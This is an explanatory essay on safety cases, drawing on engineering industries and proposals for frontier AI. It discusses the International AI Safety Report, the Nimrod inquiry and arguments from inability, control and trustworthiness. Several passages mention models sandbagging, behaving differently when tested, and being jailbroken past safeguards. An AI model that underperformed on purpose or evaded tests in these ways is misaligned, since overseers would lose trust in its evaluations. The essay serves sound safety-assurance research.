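# Safety cases from engineering industries in the International AI Safety Report

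## What the Report and its update say about safety cases

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a technology is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write them for aircraft, railways and military equipment so that a regulator or other reviewer can check the reasoning behind a safety claim as well as the test results. Researchers and governments have recently asked whether the companies that build the most capable AI systems could write them too. The *International AI Safety Report*, an international survey of AI risk chaired by Yoshua Bengio (2025), and its short November 2025 supplement, the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), both describe the idea.

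The Report began at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, led the work, and 96 experts contributed, including a panel of nominees from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the full Report in January 2025. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The British government published the Report, but the writers had full discretion over its content. They recommend no specific policies, so their passages on safety cases describe an option and do not endorse a requirement.

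A safety case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. For a passenger lift in an office block, the claim is that the lift is acceptably safe for carrying up to eight people between the building's floors. The argument breaks that claim into pieces that somebody can check. The worst hazard (an event that could cause harm) is a falling car. The car would fall only if all its ropes broke and the brake that clamps it to its guide rails then failed too. The evidence consists of the rope certificates, the record of a test in which engineers tripped the brake with a full load, and the inspection log.

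Each part can go wrong separately. The argument may be mistaken even if the certificates are genuine, for instance if damp in the shaft corrodes the ropes and the brake together. The claim also holds only in its own context, so this file does not show that the lift is safe to use during a fire.

### The January 2025 text

The Report discusses safety cases mostly in chapter 3, on technical approaches to risk management. The key points that open section 3.1 list them among traditional risk management practices, along with safety by design, audits and redundancy. These practices "provide a foundation, but must be adapted", because general-purpose AI changes quickly, has very broad uses and interacts with its surroundings in complicated ways.

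A table in the same section sorts about thirty practices into five stages: identifying risks, assessing them, evaluating whether they are acceptable, mitigating them, and governing the whole process. It lists safety cases under mitigation, along with practices such as defence in depth (several independent layers of protection) and if-then commitments (promises to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability).

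This is a slightly odd place for safety cases because, unlike a second layer of protection, a safety case doesn't lower the risk on its own. In the lift, the brake is the mitigation and the safety case is the file that explains why the brake is enough. The table entry opens by stating that safety cases require developers to demonstrate safety. That requirement may explain the placement, since a developer who has to demonstrate safety will probably add safeguards until the demonstration succeeds.

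The fullest passage comes a few pages later, under the heading "Lessons from other fields". It suggests cautiously that safety cases "could provide a useful way" for policymakers to explore hazards and risk mitigations, which is a much more modest use than licensing a product. It then describes existing industries, where developers of safety-critical technologies have to make safety cases. These "put the burden of proof on the developer" to show that the product stays below the maximum risk thresholds set by a regulator. To do so, the developer identifies hazards, models the scenarios in which they could lead to harm, and evaluates the measures it has taken against them.

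The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce. If a regulator has to prove that a product is dangerous, a lack of evidence works in the developer's favour, whereas under a safety case regime it keeps the product off the market. This bears on what the Report calls the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may impose useless measures and those who wait for proof may act too late. In its key findings, the Report notes, without using the term "safety case", that some emerging frameworks for AI require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a new model.

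But this arrangement depends on a regulator with a risk threshold, and general-purpose AI mostly had neither. The Report says in section 3.1 that AI companies often decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate, and in section 3.4 that no viable method exists for rigorously quantifying the risk of unforeseen failures in large general-purpose systems. Its sentence on the burden of proof therefore describes other industries, and the Report says only that the approach "could" extend to AI.

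As an example, the passage says that a safety case for general-purpose AI might show that a system is incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with a great deal of computing power. An argument that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to do a given harm is known as an inability argument. The one in the example would be hard to support, to judge by other parts of the Report. The Report calls it intractable to test a general-purpose system exhaustively in all the contexts where people will use it, and describes existing evaluations as mainly "spot checks", which often miss hazards. It also says that a small amount of well-chosen extra training can make a finished model much more capable in a specific domain, so a sound safety case might not remain sound after such training. A safety case only has to show acceptable safety,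 not certainty, but spot checks would still have difficulty covering "any realistic setting".

Section 3.3, on identifying and assessing risk, returns to safety cases twice. It first says that researchers have begun to adapt several conventional techniques to AI products, including hazard analysis, safety cases and the bowtie method (a diagram of the controls that come before and after an accident), but that more research is needed. It later contrasts AI development with conventional engineering, where people assess risk during design and use what they learn to change the design. AI developers tend to build first and test afterwards, and they keep the testing largely separate from the work of reducing risk. Adapting safety cases to general-purpose AI would therefore take "both a cultural shift and further research".

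The order matters because the lift's engineers could choose the number of ropes with the argument already in mind. An AI developer with a finished model has to look for evidence about something that a training process produced and that nobody designed part by part. The Report compares the current understanding of such models to that of growing brains or biological cells rather than aeroplanes or power plants. Some companies also gave outside evaluators only several days with a new model before its release. A cultural shift might fix the schedule, but it would not by itself make the models easier to understand, which is presumably why the sentence includes a call for research too.

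The glossary adds that the developer typically produces the safety case, and that developers or regulators can base important decisions on it, such as whether to deploy a system.

### Which industries the documents name

The passages do not agree on where safety cases come from.

| Passage | Industries | Status of safety cases there |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, table in section 3.1 | Defence, aerospace, railways | Common |
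| January 2025, text of section 3.1 | Aviation, medical devices, defence software | Compulsory for developers |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Aviation, nuclear engineering | The model from which AI developers adapt them |

Aviation, or aerospace, is the only industry in all three rows. No passage gives the list "nuclear, aviation and defence". The table describes safety cases as common in the industries it lists, while the text says developers are required to produce them, which is a much stronger claim about how regulation works.

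Section 3.1 of the January text uses nuclear power to illustrate methods other than safety cases. One is probabilistic risk assessment. Some nuclear regulators require reactor operators to calculate the probability of certain accidents and keep the results below fixed limits. The Report describes it as an advantage that a publicly accountable body decides how much risk is acceptable and that outsiders can see the figure. It adds that the method is not yet typical for general-purpose AI, because the risks are so hard to quantify. It also uses nuclear safety as an example of defence in depth, and of routine tools such as planned inspections and keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

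The update, published ten months later, lists nuclear engineering as one of its two examples of fields with safety cases. It does not explain the change, but the two texts are compatible because an industry can use both methods. A probabilistic assessment produces a number to compare with a limit, and a safety case can include that number as evidence, along with the reasons for believing it.

### What changed by November 2025

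The First Key Update, from October 2025, covered AI capabilities and the risks that follow from them. The second covered safeguards and risk management, and has about two paragraphs on safety cases. Bengio and colleagues put these in the part on institutions, after a discussion of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, the published policies in which companies explain how they will test their most capable models and limit the risks. At least 12 companies had such a framework by then, more than double the number at the start of the year.

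The biggest change between the January Report and the November update is in who uses safety cases. The Report described them as something policymakers could use to explore hazards, while the update said AI developers were "experimenting with" them. It reported that several leading developers referred to safety cases in their frameworks, and that some used "safety cases or equivalent analysis" to justify the mitigations they adopt when a model reaches a capability threshold. The phrase "or equivalent analysis" could cover much that is not a safety case, and the references for the sentence are the companies' own documents. Those documents are decent evidence that companies have adopted the vocabulary, but weaker evidence that anyone has produced a complete argument of the kind an aviation regulator would recognise.

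The update's passage does not mention the regulator. The update also has no counterpart to the January sentence about the burden of proof, and the thresholds it refers to are ones that companies define for themselves. The update surveys recent developments, which in those ten months had happened mostly inside companies, and policy recommendations are outside its scope, as they were outside the Report's, so these differences should not be read as a change of mind. But the Report describes a developer who has to persuade somebody who can refuse, while in the arrangement the update describes, a company may both write the case and decide whether it is good enough.

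The argument that a safety case would probably need to make had also changed. According to the update, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released new models with enhanced safeguards during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. A developer in that position can no longer argue, as in the January example, that its model is incapable of causing the harm. It has to argue that its safeguards will hold, but the update reports that attackers who had ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time.

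### The 2026 Report

In the second full edition, from February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) moved safety cases from risk mitigation to risk analysis and evaluation, the stage at which someone determines the level of risk and compares it with a standard of what is acceptable. That category suits an argument about acceptable safety better. The definition in the table is almost word for word the one from January 2025, but they replaced the mention of industries with a note that recent literature has explored safety cases for frontier AI and that some company frameworks refer to them.

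The section on risk management practices contains one further mention, the most concrete in the series. Company frameworks commonly require an evaluation of a model's capabilities before the developer applies any safeguards, and "a residual risk analysis or a safety case" afterwards. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. By 2026, then, the safety case has a definite place in the sequence of steps, but only as one of two options. The text does not specify how the two differ, and a company could presumably satisfy its own framework with the less demanding one.

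In this section, Bengio and colleagues contrast AI frameworks with risk management in aviation and nuclear power, which uses explicit quantitative thresholds where the AI frameworks typically do not. They also find no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Both gaps concern the parts of the January description that do not depend on the developer: the limit and the person who checks the case against it. The glossary still allows for both regulators and developers to base decisions on safety cases, in nearly the same words as the year before.

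### Limitations the documents state

The January text gives two limitations, and both could apply to a safety case in any industry. The first is that a case may leave out important risks, and a reviewer who reads only the case cannot easily notice what is missing. The Report suggests reviewing it alongside a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is unsafe. The second is that the regulator, or a suitable third party, needs enough expertise and resources of its own to judge the case, even though the Report lists as strengths that safety cases draw on the developer's technical expertise and lend themselves to third-party review. This requirement is a serious one for AI because, as section 3.2 of the Report explains, much of the cutting-edge work takes place inside private companies, which often share little about their systems.

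The November update doesn't repeat either point or report progress on them. Its own reservations are specific to AI. It judges adoption to be limited and inconsistent, then turns to an OECD analysis of how companies document their controls. Bengio and colleagues also cite other studies, which found that leading firms often had no system for connecting actual incidents to their safety documentation, and that evaluation reports left out details readers would need to interpret them. The lack of a system for connecting incidents is a real weakness for a safety case, because an incident is the best sign that the argument was wrong somewhere, and a company has to compare the two to find out where.

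The update's last and broadest reservation is that the suitability of safety cases for general-purpose AI "remains contested". The update names no critics at that point and gives no reasons. The closest thing to a reason in the series is the state of the evidence. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what a model will do in use. They also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real deployment. If a model can behave differently when tested, as a lift rope cannot, then a good test result supports the claim less than it appears to, and careful argument elsewhere in the case will not make up the difference.

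## Evidence from regulated industries and accident inquiries

In the January 2025 Report, Bengio cites four works for the statement that developers in aviation, medical devices and defence software "are required to make" safety cases. Only one of the four contains much about what industries have to do.

Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, writes in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003) that many industries have adopted safety cases. He names defence, aerospace and railways, but not medical devices, and quotes British military standards that require safety cases. His account is about Europe. The Report cites the paper from a 2004 printing.

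The other references give little support. Raz and Hillson (2005), in *A Comparative Review of Risk Management Standards*, compare the scope, steps and emphasis of nine general risk management standards, not the legal requirements for aircraft manufacturers. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, a post for the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research organisation), argue for monitoring AI after its release and never mention safety cases. The institute's earlier paper, *Safe before sale* (2023), is slightly more relevant because it compares AI models with the riskiest class of American medical devices, but comparing risks doesn't show that device makers have to write safety cases. The fourth reference, by Clymer and colleagues, is a proposal for AI.

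### Where regulators demand a safety case

British nuclear power fits the Report's description well, although the sentence doesn't mention it. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2022), written for the regulator's inspectors, states that Condition 23 of the nuclear site licence requires an operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Other conditions require periodic review of the case and a written justification before an operator builds, commissions, modifies or decommissions a plant.

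According to the same guide, this approach differs from many regimes overseas. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors on the basis of a safety analysis report, which it checks against its own detailed rules. The report includes much of what a British safety case does, such as possible accidents and protective systems. The main difference is that a British operator has to make its own argument for what is safe enough, while an American one mostly has to show that it has met the regulator's rules.

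British practice also departs from the Report's account of safety cases, in which the developer shows that risk stays below a maximum set by the regulator. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has numerical targets, but its list of common mistakes includes believing that a plant is safe enough if it meets them. The law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", even if they have already met a target. The primary purpose of the safety case is to give the operator the information it needs to run the plant safely, and the regulator is a secondary reader. Such a regime can work without a single agreed figure for acceptable risk. That might suit general-purpose AI, whose risks are hard to quantify, though someone would still have to judge what is practicable.

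Defence is the most accurate of the Report's three examples, at least for Britain. In its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the Military Aviation Authority requires the people accountable for the risk to life from a military aircraft to show in a safety case how they manage that risk. The Ministry of Defence both creates the risk and regulates it, so it keeps the regulator organisationally separate from the people who write the case. Kelly quotes a 1997 ministry standard under which a software safety case "shall" give a reasoned justification that the program meets its safety requirements.

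Civil aviation follows the safety case model less closely. According to the Military Aviation Authority, commercial aviation uses the principles of a safety case but divides the argument. The manufacturer argues for the design, the maintenance organisation for the upkeep and the airline for the operation, and nobody owns a single case for the whole. The authority thinks this works because airliners fly in a stable and well-understood context, whereas commanders may send a military aircraft to do something new in a hostile place. General-purpose AI looks more like the military aircraft in this respect. An airliner's manufacturer gets certification mainly by showing that the design complies with an airworthiness code, which includes tolerable probabilities for failures of a given severity.

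Air traffic management is closer to the Report's description. The British civil aviation regulator's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification, Risk Assessment* (CAA, 2010) also covers how to produce a safety case, and Kelly mentions safety arguments for Swedish air traffic control. So "aviation" is accurate for some parts of the industry but misleading about the part most readers will think of.

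The claim is weakest for American medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of the riskiest devices usually need approval based on clinical evidence, while makers of most moderate-risk devices show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The agency has asked for a "safety assurance case" for one type of device, infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs into the body. It did so in guidance, which does not bind manufacturers.

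### Kelly's method

Kelly's paper is more useful on how to write a safety case than on who must write one. He starts from a problem he had often seen as a reviewer, which is that safety cases contained hundreds of pages of failure analysis but almost no explanation of why it showed that the system was safe. He points out that a company can have a document called a safety case without having a safety case, because the document contains no compelling argument.

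Kelly's remedy is Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing the argument as a tree. The top of the tree is a goal, which is a claim about the system. Below it, the writer places strategies for supporting the claim, which lead to smaller goals. Each branch ends in a piece of evidence, which Kelly calls a solution. Notes at the side record the context, such as what "normal operation" means.

One of his examples is a safety case for the control system of an industrial press. Its top claim is that the system's logic is free of faults. The first strategy for supporting this claim is to show that the system satisfies all its safety requirements, and the second is to show that the software is free of every hazard the engineers have identified. One of the smaller claims is that the press can close at a dangerous moment only if a component fails. The evidence for it is a fault tree (a diagram of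 the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident) and a set of tests aimed at that hazard. A reviewer who distrusts the tests can see which claim depends on them.

Engineers extend the tree as the design develops. Before a detailed design exists, they plan the safety work, collect the applicable standards, list hazards from a rough outline of the system, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and set tolerable failure rates. They then write a preliminary safety case stating what they intend to argue and what evidence they expect to have. In Kelly's outline for a new car brake, the claims are that the designers have dealt with the hazards, that the brake complies with the law and relevant standards, and that it is safer than existing brakes.

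The developer shows this outline to the customer or regulator, who can object to the approach while it is still easy to change. An interim case follows the initial design, and an operational case containing the complete evidence comes just before the system enters service. Some regimes add further stages. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the operator had to present safety cases before loading fuel, before generating power and before sending power to the grid.

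Starting a safety case early is partly a way to save money. Kelly retells how British Nuclear Fuels designed a plant at Sellafield, where the designers completed a firm proposal before passing it to the safety department. The safety staff found hazards that made a convincing case impossible. An expensive redesign had the same result, and the team reached an acceptable design only on the third redesign, when it included the safety case in the design requirements. A late case also tends to be weaker, because its writers have to defend a design they had no say in. They end up relying on probability estimates where they might otherwise have asked for a protective feature.

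Kelly's three versions of the safety case end as the system enters service. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, by Kelly and McDermid, covers what happens afterwards. New regulations, new evidence and design changes can each undermine the original argument, so engineers have to assess the effect of each. The tree should help, because engineers can start from the altered part and follow the links up to the claims that depend on it. But Kelly and McDermid report that many safety engineers were finding maintenance difficult. The problems that the Office for Nuclear Regulation still lists from its own experience include safety cases that no longer match the actual plant and cases that ignore the cumulative effect of modifications.

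### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Helmand, Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, later told a nuclear industry audience that the cause was technical failure alone. Fuel had leaked, and an exposed hot pipe had ignited it (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The Nimrod had a safety case, completed about eighteen months before the fire.

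BAE Systems drew up the Nimrod safety case for the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, advised that team. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which called the work "a lamentable job from start to finish". It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

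BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave finds in the executive summary, reprinted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, that the company gave its customer and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The safety case also wrongly treated the hazard that destroyed XV230, a fuel leak and fire in that part of the aircraft, as improbable.

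The Report cites the Nimrod Review to show that a safety case may leave out important risks. The Review supports this, but many of the Nimrod's hazards were listed in the safety case with nothing done about them. A reader who counted the entries could presumably have seen this, so the failure lay with the safety case's reviewers as well as its writers.

Haddon-Cave then listed twelve faults that he considered common to safety cases in general, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation reproduces them for its inspectors. Project teams routinely paid consultants who might never have seen the aircraft and who produced long documents partly to justify the invoice. Safety cases for old aircraft described them as designed and left out the effects of age. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft were too little involved. Operators at the Nimrod's base didn't know the original safety case existed,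 and the full version was accessible from only one computer terminal at BAE Systems.

Some of these cases relied on the aircraft's history. In *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, Human Factors 101 reports that the Review countered this kind of argument with the example of the Challenger space shuttle, which an analysis of past incidents alone could have rated safe the day before it exploded in 1986.

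The inquiry wanted to reform safety cases rather than abandon them. The ministry accepted 80 of its 84 recommendations, and in a statement that December, Haddon-Cave (2009, *Nimrod Review*) welcomed "a new approach to Safety Cases", an independent airworthiness authority and a new structure of duty holders. According to *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a summary by the consultancy Risktec, he proposed replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases" that would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. The AI Safety Report uses "risk case" differently, for a case in which outside experts argue that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave's Risk Case would still come from the organisation that runs the aircraft.

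The reform only partly worked. The Military Aviation Authority admits in its manual that military safety cases were all too often just collections of evidence, with nothing linking that evidence to the claim. Kelly had made nearly the same complaint years earlier. The problem prompted the authority to commission research and revise its rules.

### Leveson's objection

One of the twelve faults Haddon-Cave found is that safety cases tend to argue that a platform is safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe, so they become self-fulfilling prophecies. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the method itself for this reason. She argues that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence of danger. If she is right, shorter documents and more input from pilots won't be enough,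 because even honest and competent authors would have this bias.

The AI Safety Report cites Leveson's 2011 article *Applying Systems Thinking to Analyze and Learn from Events* alongside the Nimrod Review. The article is about how engineers explain accidents and learn from them, so it is at best indirect support for a statement about what safety cases leave out. Her direct criticism of safety cases would have been the better reference.

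Defenders of the method reasonably reply that a safety case is written so that somebody can challenge it. The Military Aviation Authority compares it to a case in court, where cross-examination exposes arguments that the evidence doesn't support, except that nobody presumes the aircraft is safe. A written argument is easier to challenge than one the reader has to guess. The Office for Nuclear Regulation likewise warns inspectors about a "good news culture" and tells them to assume that a plant is unsafe until the operator has proved otherwise.

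Defenders of safety cases also concede many problems. In 2008, the year before the Review, Kelly published a list of "traps", including the "apologetic" safety case, which avoids uncomfortable truths so that the developer doesn't have to redesign the product. The *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) from the SCSC, a British club of safety practitioners, focuses on topics where its working group sees weaknesses or poor practice.

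People whose job included checking the Nimrod safety case accepted it. Haddon-Cave also quotes a former railway inspector, who told an earlier inquiry that auditors tended to chase paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The reply to Leveson therefore holds only where a reviewer has the time, knowledge and independence to look for danger. A company that reviews its own case would find it hard to provide such a reviewer.

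### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

The spread of safety cases is usually explained as a response to disasters. An explosion and fire on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to regulations in 1992 that required safety cases offshore, and railway regulations followed in 1994. Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, traces the history back to the Windscale nuclear accident of the 1950s. In his account, these industries already had safety standards, often in the form of prescriptive codes, but nobody had required them to show that they had thought about safety systematically. This history explains why regulators adopted safety cases, but it doesn't show whether they worked.

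A fall in offshore deaths after 1992 would, on its own, be weak evidence that safety cases work. The Piper Alpha disaster in 1988 accounts for so many of the earlier deaths that almost any later period would look better. Responsibility for offshore safety also moved from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive at about the same time, and a new regulator might have reduced accidents under the old rules too. Oil and gas leaks would be a better measure than deaths because they happen often enough to show a trend. Even then, a researcher would want to compare the results with a similar offshore industry without safety cases, which is difficult because countries differ in the age of their platforms, their weather and how fully companies report leaks.

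Advocates of safety cases mostly cite benefits other than a measured fall in accidents. The Military Aviation Authority lists five, all plausible: engineers fix problems earlier, record design decisions and target their tests better; managers make better-informed choices; and operators understand how their work supports the argument. Stein and Dunlop write that monitoring and investigation by transport safety boards sharply reduced fatalities, though only in high-income countries. If so, their paper, which the Report cites, is better evidence for investigating accidents than for writing safety cases.

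Haddon-Cave's inquiry used documents and witnesses to trace how a particular safety case went wrong and who failed to notice, which no accident rate would show. But because inquiries follow accidents, they cannot show how many poor safety cases did no harm or how many good ones prevented an accident.

Accident inquiries also have difficulty separating the effect of the safety case from that of other factors. Chapter 13 of the Nimrod Review lists repeated reorganisations of the bodies that bought and supported military equipment, including a programme from 2002 to cut staff by 20 to 40 per cent. Either a sound safety case or a better-staffed team with time to question a bad one might have saved XV230.

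## Arguments and worked examples for AI safety cases

The Second Key Update describes safety cases as an idea adapted from aviation and nuclear engineering, but the eight research papers it cites for this are all about AI. These proposals, templates and sketches can show how a developer would build an argument and what evidence it would need. Showing that the argument works in practice would take a record of real systems whose developers relied on such arguments.

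The eight papers also come from a small group of people. Joshua Clymer or Marie Davidsen Buhl, both AI safety researchers, co-wrote seven of them. The exception is *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), from the University of York, where Kelly worked. John McDermid, who co-wrote it, is one of the Report's 23 senior advisers. Because he is one of so many, there is little reason to suspect the citation, but the paper and the Report are not fully independent.

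### Four types of argument

The January Report's main source on safety cases for AI is *Safety Cases* by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024). They define a safety case as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, for example that the probability is below 0.1 per cent over the period of use. Their method has six steps:

1. Describe everything the developer plans to release, including other software and human reviewers, and the setting.
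2. Replace the vague aim of avoiding catastrophe with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for instance that customers who may retrain the model will obey the terms of service.
4. Divide the whole, which may include millions of running copies, into smaller subsystems.
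5. Estimate the risk that each subsystem causes one of the outcomes alone.
6. Estimate the risk that several cause it together.

Most of the paper covers the arguments a developer could use in the last two steps. Clymer and colleagues sort these arguments into four types and illustrate them with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond.

| Type | What the developer argues | Why the diamond is safe |
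|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting | The robber is an infant |
| Control | The system could not cause the harm, given the restrictions on it | The robber is in jail |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause the harm but reliably behaves well | The robber does not steal |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the system to be safe | The head of the security company vouches for it |

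Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as their systems become more capable. They rate tests for dangerous capabilities, the basis of an inability argument, as practical and potentially strong evidence. They consider these tests a poor fit for very capable systems, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. None of their sixteen example arguments gets the top rating for all three of practicality, strength and scalability.

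The January Report's example, a system that could not cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting, repeats Clymer and colleagues' definition of an inability argument almost word for word. The example includes unmonitored servers and large computing power to rule out reliance on any safeguard. If a system would be harmless even after someone stole and retrained it, the developer doesn't have to show that its filters work. It is easy to believe that GPT-2, an early language model, would be harmless even then, and Clymer and colleagues consider it unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

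For a stronger system, the developer must do much more. A red team (testers who act as attackers) lists ways to cause harm and designs "proxy tasks", which are safe tasks that anyone using those methods would have to be capable of. The system must fail these tasks even after extra training on them, and must keep failing as people modify it. The red team also has to be roughly as inventive as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues accept that the red team will miss some threats, so they recommend a margin of safety in which the system also fails much easier versions of the dangerous task.

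The risk case, which the January Report took from this paper, addresses the same weakness. Outside experts would argue against the developer, each side would respond to the other, and the regulator would decide after hearing both. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators fund the outside experts so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

In the conference paper *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have already reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that these were originally meant to replace safety cases. The objection is historically fair, but it concerns Haddon-Cave's Risk Case, so the ministry's decision is weak evidence against having outsiders write an opposing argument. The practical difficulty is that outsiders can't argue well about a model they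 have had access to for only a few days.

### A template for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for one kind of harm. Goemans, Buhl and their colleagues are from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the British government's AI Safety Institute. The template gives the structure of the argument, and the developer supplies the test results.

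The top claim is that the model would pose no unacceptable cyber risk if released. Goemans and colleagues express the limit in words because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical limit. They leave others to decide what is acceptable. A case could therefore fail on this claim just because the developer and its critics mean different things by "unacceptable".

The template then divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Developers can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the developer promises to monitor the model's use, revise the case if a new attack appears, and withdraw the model in an emergency. But an attack could do its damage faster than anyone can respond, the developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product, and it can't recall a model whose weights are public. Feakins and colleagues criticise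 this part of the template for going from claim to evidence without an argument. That argument would be hard to supply, because a monitoring plan shows only that the developer might notice a novel attack, not that the model poses no unacceptable risk of one.

For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the AI model helps a person with technical skills but no security expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer tests the easiest risk models, on the assumption that an AI model that can't help with basic attacks can't help with advanced ones. Goemans and colleagues point out that governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer's list of risk models may be incomplete. The assumption about easy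 attacks is also less reliable for AI than for people, because an AI model can fail at a simple task and still succeed at a hard one.

The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a test system to find a hidden string of characters. They are easy to mark because the player either finds the string or doesn't. To set the pass mark, the developer should ideally give the same exercises to non-experts and apprentices with only internet search to help them. Volunteers may be less determined than criminals, and a developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose exercises the model does badly on. A model might also combine several moderate skills to do more than one would expect from its separate scores.

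Finally, the developer runs the tests, with the model working alone or assisting a person. A low score supports the safety case only if the testers drew out the model's full ability with good prompts, software tools and extra training. Even careful testers may get less out of the model than a government that can train it on its own secret database of software vulnerabilities. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of this, but that assumption is weaker now that models more often recognise when they are being tested.

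All of these steps have to hold. The template treats each claim as either true or false, which Goemans and colleagues list as a limitation. If a case needed ten independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 60 per cent.

AI has also become much better at this kind of work since the template appeared in November 2024. By late 2025, Bengio was reporting progress in coding and autonomous operation, and emerging risks from cyber offence. Leading models now do much professional programming with little supervision. It would be very hard to argue that such a model can't raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice, so in practice developers can no longer use this inability argument for leading models.

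This argument could still work for smaller models, or for harms that require much more skill. It matters most for models with public weights, because their developers have few alternatives. Clymer and colleagues require secure weights for any control argument, and Bengio reports that people can reverse some techniques for removing harmful knowledge by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples. As open-weight models improve, their developers may have no good arguments left.

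Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) predicted in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers would use inability arguments first, but only for a time. They also warned that researchers know much less about how to support the other types of argument, which developers will need when their systems are more dangerous.

### How much testing a claim needs

A developer who argues that its safeguards hold, or that its model reliably behaves well, is making a claim about how often failures happen. The following calculation is the author's own. Suppose a model fails each test with probability *p*. It then passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound, which is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. For large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm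 of 0.05 is about −3.

To support a limit of one failure in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the developer needs about 47,000. This limit is not strict, since a model that handled ten million requests a day could fail a thousand times a day and still meet it.

Limits on catastrophes are far stricter. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a less than one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the same formula, showing this directly would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer would have to infer the probability from evidence about the parts.

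The 3/*n* formula also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker with a trick that works half the time. The true failure rate is then one in 2,000, five times the limit. If the testers never try the trick, the model can pass 30,000 tests, or 30 million, and still be over the limit.

Clymer and colleagues call this kind of mismatch distribution shift. For example, users may collectively put more effort than evaluators into finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They use "black swan" for an input so rare that testers never sample it, though it turns up in real use. A more ordinary problem is that the tests may not be independent. A set of 30,000 tests made up of 300 questions, each reworded a hundred times, may provide little more evidence than 300 tests, which would support a limit of only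 one in 100.

### Replies to the technical objections

The January Report gives several technical reasons to doubt that developers can assure the safety of general-purpose AI. People use it in open-ended ways, its developers have a poor understanding of how it works internally, and nobody can yet give guarantees of the form "System X will not do Y".

The lack of guarantees is the least damaging of these problems, because a safety case only has to show that the risk is acceptable. But a developer still needs good reasons to believe this, and the open-ended uses and poor understanding of AI systems make such reasons harder to find.

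Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody can assess every scenario of open-ended use. They suggest that a developer limit the scope of its case, for example by excluding certain uses or covering one application instead of a general release. The case could also allow for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts people use with the model, after which the developer would need a new case. These limits are sensible, but they protect people only if the developer can enforce them, and most developers want a general release.

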